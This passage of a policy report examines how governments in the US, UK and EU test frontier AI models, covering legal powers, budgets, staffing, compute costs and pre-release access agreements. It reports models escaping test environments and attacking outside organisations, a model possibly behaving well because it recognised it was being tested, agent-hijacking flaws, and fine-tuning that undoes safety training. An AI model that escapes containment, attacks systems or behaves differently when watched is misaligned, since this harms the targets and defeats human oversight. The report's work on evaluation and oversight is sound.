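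Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing that day, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them. If the details were not published, a company that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms, and Congress and the public could not check whether the government was following its own procedure.

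The US government once had a stronger claim to information. In October 2023, President Biden used an existing law on defence production to issue Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, the next president could revoke it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

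### Bills in Congress

The testing center, CAISSI, has a similarly weak legal basis. In June 2025, when it took the name CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and gave it new tasks. These included testing American and foreign models for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and reaching voluntary agreements with companies, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In 2024, that committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a similar center by statute, but the bill never became law.

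A statute of that kind would give the center a firmer legal basis but would not by itself let it demand a model. Among bills that address testing, the Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain AI systems before deployment. That bill focuses on discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing, so it would do little about models that can hack or help make weapons. The service also cites a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

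In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that goes much further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would grant almost every power on the scale, but to a department that does not now run the main civilian testing programme. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

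### California and New York

In the absence of a federal law, states have passed their own. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact.

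SB 53 also gives California a regular flow of information that Britain lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which covers the period before release. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that broke into another company's computers might not qualify.

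New York's RAISE Act now resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, leaving a law that relies on disclosure.

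The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million in less than 20 minutes, and would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a prosecution. Both laws may also stop applying for a time. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The European Union

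Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has nearly the whole scale in a single law. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

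Four articles of the EU AI Act contain the Commission's main powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through the software interface that customers use or by other technical means. Article 93 lets it require compliance or measures that reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine developers for refusing access or giving false answers, as well as for breaching the main rules.

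The maximum fine for the developer with $30 billion in revenue would be $900 million, which gives it some reason to take even informal requests from the AI Office seriously.

These powers still do not create a licensing system, because a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval and the AI Office does not have to test it first. The Act also gives fairly little detail on how developers should use outside evaluators. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

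Signatories of the code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The developer still chooses the evaluator, as American companies choose their auditors, but under the code a regulator can ask about the choice.

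Incident reports are the other regular source of information. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this duty matters because a regulator cannot ask about a danger it doesn't know about. The institute also warns that the duty's usefulness depends on how a serious incident is defined. The Act defines one by the harm that results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which leaves out most near misses. The British government has said it will look at how companies could identify and report near misses too.

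### The first European test

In the summer of 2026, the Commission got an early reason to use its powers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

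The AI Office started low on the scale, by demanding information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the office had first decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

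Formal proceedings could follow in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That would be about five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A legal power that takes months to use can punish a mistake and influence later releases, but it will seldom affect the release at hand.

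The investigations may also fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these two incidents, which both happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, the people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

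Both sides have a respectable argument. The lawyers can rely on the plain words of the exemption, which exists so that researchers can experiment without seeking EU approval. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before launch were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved real computers at Hugging Face, but that exclusion seems to be meant for planned trials rather than unplanned events like this one.

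If the companies win the dispute, the EU's powers will begin roughly at launch, after employees have been using a model for weeks and after the kind of failure that happened in the summer. A legislature drafting a new law can avoid the dispute by making duties begin at an event inside the company, such as the first use of a model by staff outside the team that built it, or the first test in which the model can act on its own with tools. Ordinary academic research would remain exempt because few universities train models near the frontier.

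### What compulsion gains and costs

The greatest advantage of a legal duty to give evaluators access is that it covers developers that would rather not cooperate. The companies most willing to invite evaluators in are unlikely to be the only ones with dangerous models. A legal duty also makes access more predictable. A British law could not have stopped the White House from asking American companies to withhold models from AISI in the autumn of 2026, but it would have given the companies a reason to refuse, or at least a consequence for agreeing.

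Delay is harmful, particularly when defenders need a new model to find flaws before attackers do, and critics of compulsion worry that it would slow releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. Even if every other cause affected Britain and the EU equally, the AI Act could account for only the difference of four percentage points. These figures do not show that a duty to allow testing would add much delay.

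The stronger argument is that the threat of fines may make developers less candid. An engineer who expects a fine may answer only what is asked. Outside testers with two weeks need engineers to volunteer more than that, because the developer's staff already know where the weak points are. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work with the British and American testing bodies, reported by Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2025, for which the developers gave deep access to their systems. OpenAI said it fixed, within one business day, flaws that American testers had found in one of its agents.

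That cooperation concerned flaws that both sides wanted to fix, so it provides less evidence about cases where the developer's interests differ from the public's, such as an embarrassing incident or a result that would delay a launch. In the European case, the companies voluntarily disclosed the incidents, but the AI Office found the information insufficient and had to demand the rest.

Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join the American scheme, those that stay out will come under informal pressure. A developer under that pressure has most of the burdens of regulation without the protections a statute could provide, since an unpublished framework gives it no deadline that binds the government and no right of appeal.

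Aviation offers one way to encourage people to report their mistakes while keeping the rules compulsory. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator, the FAA, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

An AI law could separate disclosure from punishment in a similar way. It could require developers to give the testing institute early access and full answers, and let the regulator fine them for refusing, lying or concealing an incident. The regulator would not fine a developer solely for what the tests found or what an engineer admitted while helping the testers. The institute would have no role in enforcement, so its staff could keep working with developers much as AISI does now.

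The regulator would still need to act on what the institute found. Publishing the findings is the mildest option and should be the normal one, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The law should allow the regulator to impose conditions on a release, or stop it, only for serious risks and on published grounds. The regulator should have to give written reasons, and the developer should have a quick appeal. Any halt should expire after a short fixed period unless the regulator renews it, so that an unsure official cannot keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

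## Funding and staffing

Legal powers achieve little without people to use them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), gives an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the state could not enforce them. When it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, four inspectors had to cover thousands of mills. A government that sets up a testing body for AI has to decide how many people to hire, how much computing power to buy and who should pay.

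### What the published figures cover

The main public bodies publish figures that count different things:

| Body | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | Financial year 2025/26 | The whole institute, including its research |
| AISI | £60 million a year | Plan for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Keeping current operations going |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Announced in October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
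| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | July 2026 | Technical staff only, not policy or operations |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | November 2026 | The whole center |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff | Commission plan of May 2024 | The whole office, including lawyers and policy staff; one of its five units handled AI safety |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | Call for tenders in 2025 | Outside contractors who help assess the risks of general-purpose models |

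AISI is the best funded of the three for testing, but its basic budget is shrinking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cut the institute's planned allocation from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the 2029/30 allocation will buy about 18% less than the 2025/26 one.

According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AISI will receive an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over the last three years of the existing plan, that would bring its budget to £100 million a year. Spending it faster would let the institute grow sooner, but its budget would then fall more sharply.

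CAISI has far less to spend than AISI. ABC News puts its budget at one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI and so seems to leave out the October money. CAISI has also lost staff. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. That sum is the value of a national programme shared with other researchers, so it should not be counted in the institute's budget. Public supercomputers are most useful for the institute's own research and for running models that anyone can download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control, so an evaluator who wants to run those models for longer must either pay or get free credits from the developer.

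### Hiring specialists into the civil service

British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts through fair and open competition, which can take months. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 AISI asked the commission for help, arguing that it had to set up quickly and that the rest of government lacked the skills AISI needed.

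The commission piloted "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without the usual competition, provided that the posts were of an agreed type and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exceptions. When the pilot went well, the commission raised the number of exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes every exception for senior posts, so outsiders can see who got those jobs without the usual competition.

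These appointments are temporary. *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2025), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, gives the limit as two years. A list from the Civil Service Commission (2025) shows that even AISI's Head of Testing was a temporary appointment, approved for 24 months. DSIT's *Response* to an information request about such appointments confirms that many of the department's exceptions were short-term technical hires for the institute.

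Two years is a short term for this job because a new tester needs security clearance and has to learn the institute's methods and how each developer's safeguards work. If half of a hundred technical staff were on two-year terms, the institute would have to replace 25 of them every year, or persuade them to compete for permanent posts, even if nobody left early. A new body could use the fast route to get started and hold an open competition for each post after about 18 months, before the temporary appointment ends.

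AISI advertises a higher salary for its chief research officer than for its director, who runs the institute. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offers £230,000 to £240,000 a year, while AISI advertises the director's post at £100,000 to £162,500, the usual civil service range for that grade. The gap of at least £67,500 suggests that the government is more willing to depart from its pay scales for scarce technical skill than for management.

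Early access to models that few people outside the developers can study may help AISI attract specialists for less than companies pay. If developers stopped sharing models, the institute would lose that advantage and could lose staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff by taking on other jobs, such as funding research or leading the public sector's use of AI.

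### The price of an adequate test

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a set of tasks and letting it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A small budget saves money but can lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. An official who saw only the low-budget result would underestimate the length of hacking task a model could complete by a factor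 of about seven.

Low token budgets also make progress look slower. AISI previously estimated, at 2.5 million tokens per task, that leading models' time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A government that plans future testing from the 2.5-million-token estimate will hire too late.

A larger budget does not raise scores in every subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on difficult mathematics by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the gain varied widely between models. On one set of software tasks, nearly doubling the limit from 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and medical questions showed almost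 no gain. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Within cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but brought no meaningful gain on a test of defensive work.

Evaluators should raise the budget until the scores level off, and state the budget in their reports. If the scores are still rising when the money runs out, they show only the least the model can do, and evaluators cannot use them to claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

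Computing is still cheap for tasks of moderate length. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues had models attempt each of 71 hacking tasks five times. At $10 a run, those 355 runs would cost $3,550 for one model, or $142,000 a year for 40 models. Testing each model both with and without its safeguards would double the cost, which would still be less than the salaries of a few specialists.

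Longer tasks could change this. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs.

If AISI's most expensive run used all of its 50 million tokens, a billion tokens at the same price would cost up to $1,200. Running 100 tasks with a billion tokens per attempt and five attempts at each would then cost roughly $600,000 per model, or $24 million a year for 40 models. CAISSI's whole budget would pay for less than half of that. Prices per token are falling, but newer models make better use of large token budgets, so evaluators will have reasons to buy more tokens.

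Testing bodies can cut costs with optstop, a free tool from the AI Security Institute that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The institute is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until those predictions prove reliable, a testing body could start every model on a moderate budget and save the largest budgets for abilities that seem close to a danger threshold.

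### A staffing estimate

The number of testers a country needs depends mainly on how many models it tests and how long each test takes. For example, if 40 models a year need testing and each test takes six people three weeks, the work adds up to 720 person-weeks a year. If each tester works 45 weeks a year, the testing body needs 16 full-time testers.

Forty models would be a large increase on what AISI has done so far. DSIT (2026) says that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, which comes to about a dozen a year since its founding. The next table varies the assumptions, with six people on every test:

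| Releases a year | Two-week tests | Three-week tests | Six-week tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 testers | 8 testers | 16 testers |
| 40 | 11 testers | 16 testers | 32 testers |
| 80 | 21 testers | 32 testers | 64 testers |

Models do not arrive at the even intervals assumed in these averages. If 40 releases fell at random through the year, three or more three-week tests would overlap about 40% of the time, and four or more about 20% of the time. Running four tests at once takes 24 people, so the body would need to employ about 28 to allow for leave and training. With only 16, it would often have to shorten a test or ask a developer to wait. The overlaps would be worse if rival companies launched models in the same few weeks.

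A body that covers several dangers needs at least two or three specialists for each, however few models it tests, because an expert in network attacks cannot fill in for a biologist who is ill.

None of these figures includes the people who invent new tests, study how to strengthen safeguards, protect the developer's secrets or run the computers. AISI employs over 100 technical staff rather than 28 because it also does this work. CAISSI could do little alone with $10 million. If a tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, 28 testers would cost $7 million, leaving $3 million for everything else.

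### Annual budgets, settlements and levies

CAISI depends on money that Congress appropriates each year. This gives legislators control over a public body and lets them increase its budget quickly after a scare. It also makes it hard to promise a specialist a job for three years or to sign a long contract for computing. Congress often passes its budgets late, and a body with $10 million has little in reserve when that happens.

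AISI's funding is part of the first multi-year budget for DSIT's research since 2022, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), which welcomes the greater security. But the funding is not guaranteed, because DSIT describes its figures as a guide and keeps the right to move money between programmes and years. A multi-year settlement can also fix a budget that soon becomes too small. AISI got a flat £60 million in October 2025, and within a year its own research had shown that adequate tests need much more computing.

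A levy on developers could raise more money as the industry grows. The best-known precedent is American drug regulation. Since 1992, Congress has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge companies for reviewing new medicines. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and in return agreed to targets for how quickly it would make decisions. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

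By that standard, a levy on AI developers could be modest. A charge of $2 million on each of 40 releases would raise $80 million, roughly AISI's budget before the October increase. But a charge per release would tempt developers to describe a new model as an update to an old one, and it would raise less in years with few releases. An annual levy on revenue avoids both problems. At 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $30 billion would pay $30 million, regardless of how many models it released.

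Drug fees also show that an agency funded by a levy still depends on the legislature. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law expires in September 2027. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not yet authorised it to collect that year's fees. The law does include a useful protection, which is that the FDA may collect the fees only if its ordinary public funding stays above a set minimum. This prevents legislators from replacing public money with the companies' money. Fees can also bias an agency towards the companies that pay them, so a levy needs rules to protect the agency's independence.

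Free credits are a weaker source of funding than public money or a levy. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, on which the Treasury is spending £100 million. The credits can pay for running the donors' own models, but not for biologists' salaries or for testing a rival's model. The donors may also decline to renew them.

Multi-year public funding suits costs that change slowly, such as permanent staff, secure buildings and research. A levy suits the costs of computing and temporary help, which rise with the number of models and the length of the tests. The regulator should set and collect the levy, so that the testers never have to bill a company whose model they are examining. For the first two or three years, public money would have to cover everything, because a legislature needs time to agree on a levy and the testing body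 must hire its testers before the first model arrives.

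## Getting access to models before release

Before release, a developer may let testers only send messages to a model, as a customer would, or may also let them retrain it, study its inner workings and question the people who built it. Press releases call both arrangements early access, but finding no problems through messages alone is much weaker evidence of safety. An access agreement, the contract or memorandum between a developer and an outside evaluator, therefore has to specify what testers can do as well as when their access starts.

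### What each level of access can establish

The simplest way for an evaluator to test whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers is to ask it for help in many different ways and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

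An evaluator needs only one dangerous answer to prove that a model can help an attacker, but needs many test requests to show that such answers are rare. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests of a certain kind all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such requests succeeds. If users sent a million of them a day, up to 1,000 a day could still succeed, and attackers may succeed more often because they do not choose their requests at random. Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these limits can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results, so even black-box testing needs a special account.

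When a model refuses a tester's request, the refusal may show only that the safeguards worked in that test. If the developer supplies a version without trained refusals and switches off the filters, a failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testers can then repeat the same requests with the safeguards on to see how much protection they add.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators may see more of it than customers do. This reasoning can indicate whether a model tried and failed, declined to try, or did badly on purpose, but does not prove it. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their answers often differ from how the models reached those answers.

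Some developers also share the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators can use these to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the model would give it only once in 100,000 attempts.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can expose abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testing a model this way matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune it themselves.

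A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves. An evaluator with access to them can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing, and can examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Sample conversations can never rule this out. Finding no trace in the model's internal activity of whether a user was conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it did not adapt its answers to their politics.

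Evaluators can learn where to look from internal documents and staff. Fine-tuning, for example, depends on settings that a developer may have spent months finding, and an evaluator with two weeks cannot rediscover them. Brundage and colleagues would also give evaluators incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, which show how the company responded to earlier warnings.

### Whether queries are enough

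Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need access to the model's internals and the developer's records. They point out that an evaluator limited to queries cannot try every possible request or test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, but their main points rest on published experiments.

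Experiments have since supported *Black-Box Access*. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work by Che and others in which attacks on a model's internals revealed abilities that ordinary prompts had missed. Che and colleagues also found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit requires, at a minimum, the ability to query the model. Queries show what the system does, while documents describe what its developer meant to build. Auditors can also put the same questions to any model, however it was built, which makes it easier to compare companies. This argument is compatible with the case for deeper access, and it is a good reason not to accept documents in place of a working model.

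Charnock and colleagues turn the debate into three access levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, possibly to a version without safeguards, and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
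| AL3 | Full use of the model's internals and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The paper's match with the code is an interpretation, since the code does not define these terms in practice. Researchers also define the labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a form of white-box access, meaning access to the whole system, while Charnock and colleagues place most fine-tuning one level lower. An agreement should therefore list what the evaluator may do rather than promise "grey-box access".

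Methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. At first, a new testing body would probably gain most from being allowed to test a model without its safeguards, read its written reasoning and fine-tune it. The body could reserve study of internals for models that seem close to a danger threshold.

### Keeping the model secure

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a real attack.

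Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights, however. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their tools through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues also describe a method in which evaluators develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. According to NIST's *Announcement*, the US testing center, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement on secure evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. The center is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is an agency of the Commerce Department.

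Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, as some now do at OpenAI. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. On-site work gives evaluators more freedom with less risk of a leak, but it costs more and makes them rely on the developer's equipment.

Some requests will still be risky, because certain combinations of internal data would let an evaluator reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else rule on the objection. In a country with an AI regulator, the regulator could appoint a technical referee who must answer within two days, so that an objection does not use up the time for testing.

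### The terms of an access agreement

An agreement first has to define which models it covers. The phrase "major new models" leaves the developer to judge whether an update is major. A clearer agreement would cover any model that reaches a given score on an agreed test, has had a large increase in training or has been given new tools.

The EU code treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate time for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. The American executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days. The draft order that President Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the draft and the June order.

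Longer access means starting before the model is final, because developers keep changing it until shortly before launch. An evaluator who starts early may test something quite different from the released product, while one who waits for the final version has little time. An agreement can require testing at both stages. For example, the evaluator might spend 15 days on an early version and the last five repeating the most important tests on the version the developer intends to release. If employees will use the model long before release, the evaluator also needs to run a shorter round of tests before they start.

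A confidentiality agreement must require the evaluator to keep the developer's secrets and the developer to keep the evaluator's test questions out of its training data. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's staff may be able to read every question, so the agreement should limit who can see the questions and set a deadline for deleting them.

Security terms should cover the people as well as the computers. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each tester needs, and logs of what each tester did. They also worry that evaluators could carry know-how from one developer to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers' own employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly hire from their competitors.

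The simplest intellectual property rule is that the developer owns the model and the evaluator owns its tests and report. If the developer owned the report, it could block publication without invoking any other clause.

The right to publish is probably the hardest term to agree on, because a developer that shares more secrets will want more control over the report. For example, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it received sensitive information, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its published report.

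A developer can reasonably ask to see a draft of the evaluator's report, correct errors and remove details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. It should not be able to remove a conclusion for being embarrassing. An agreement could give the developer ten days to comment, require written reasons for each cut, and let the evaluator publish a note of any disagreement. The regulator should still receive the full report, including anything left out of the public version.

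### Published terms in Britain and the United States

Few of these terms appear in the documents the British and American governments have published. Britain's science department, DSIT, has signed memoranda with three leading developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific about access. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, lasts for 36 months and is not legally binding.

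The other two memoranda promise less. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the partnership with AISI "may" grow to include a programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says research on abilities and security risks will continue. Neither mentions access to unreleased models. All three allow separate binding agreements, so AISI may have firmer terms that are not public. AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that provides for joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

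The American center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements set up a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release and says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part.

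The center also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither account explains which terms changed, so the public cannot tell whether the evaluators gained or lost access.

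The separate framework under the June executive order was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its terms, citing unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings. The table compares what had become public about each arrangement.

| Term | UK memoranda | US center's agreements | US framework under the executive order |
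|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Google DeepMind's frontier models; not stated for OpenAI or Anthropic | Major new models, before and after release | Closed models with advanced abilities and national security risks |
| Time before release | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 30 days |
| Version | Not stated | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | As close to release as possible |
| Confidentiality and security | Google DeepMind's refers to data protection law | Allows classified testing | Secure storage, access logs and nondisclosure rules |
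| Intellectual property | Not stated | Not stated | Protection required, details unpublished |
| Right to publish | Joint papers with Google DeepMind under a separate memorandum | Not stated | Unpublished |
| Developer's right to object | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished |
| Legal force | Not binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Governments may have reasons to keep a model's technical details secret, but an attacker could not use the number of days of access or the rules on publication. Publishing these terms would let legislators see whether a testing body had agreed to conditions that made its work impossible. It would also help smaller institutes, which now negotiate without knowing what larger ones obtained.

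Non-binding terms can also fail when an institute most needs them. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI, the second time in a month it had declined to submit one, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

### What evaluators received in practice

System cards and evaluators' reports show that access has varied widely, even among the companies that cooperate most. According to Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed such documents, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the time the EU code recommends.

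Apollo's short access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one result hard to interpret. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators determine whether that was the reason.

AISI got much deeper access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in the same year. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI received versions that did not refuse requests, and that it could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations for dangerous content. AISI found more than a dozen flaws, which led OpenAI to change its products, filters and policy enforcement. American testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. When they combined these with a trick that hijacked the agent, they could take over a user's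 session in about half of their attempts.

These cases suggest that deep access helps evaluators find flaws that developers can then fix. They are weaker evidence of what usually happens, since companies are more likely to publicise collaborations that went well.

The published record for 2026, including Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, has more detail about who tested models than about how they tested them. NIST said in May that the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That total includes tests done after release, which need no special access, so it does not show how often the center saw a model early enough to influence its launch.

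### Researchers without an agreement

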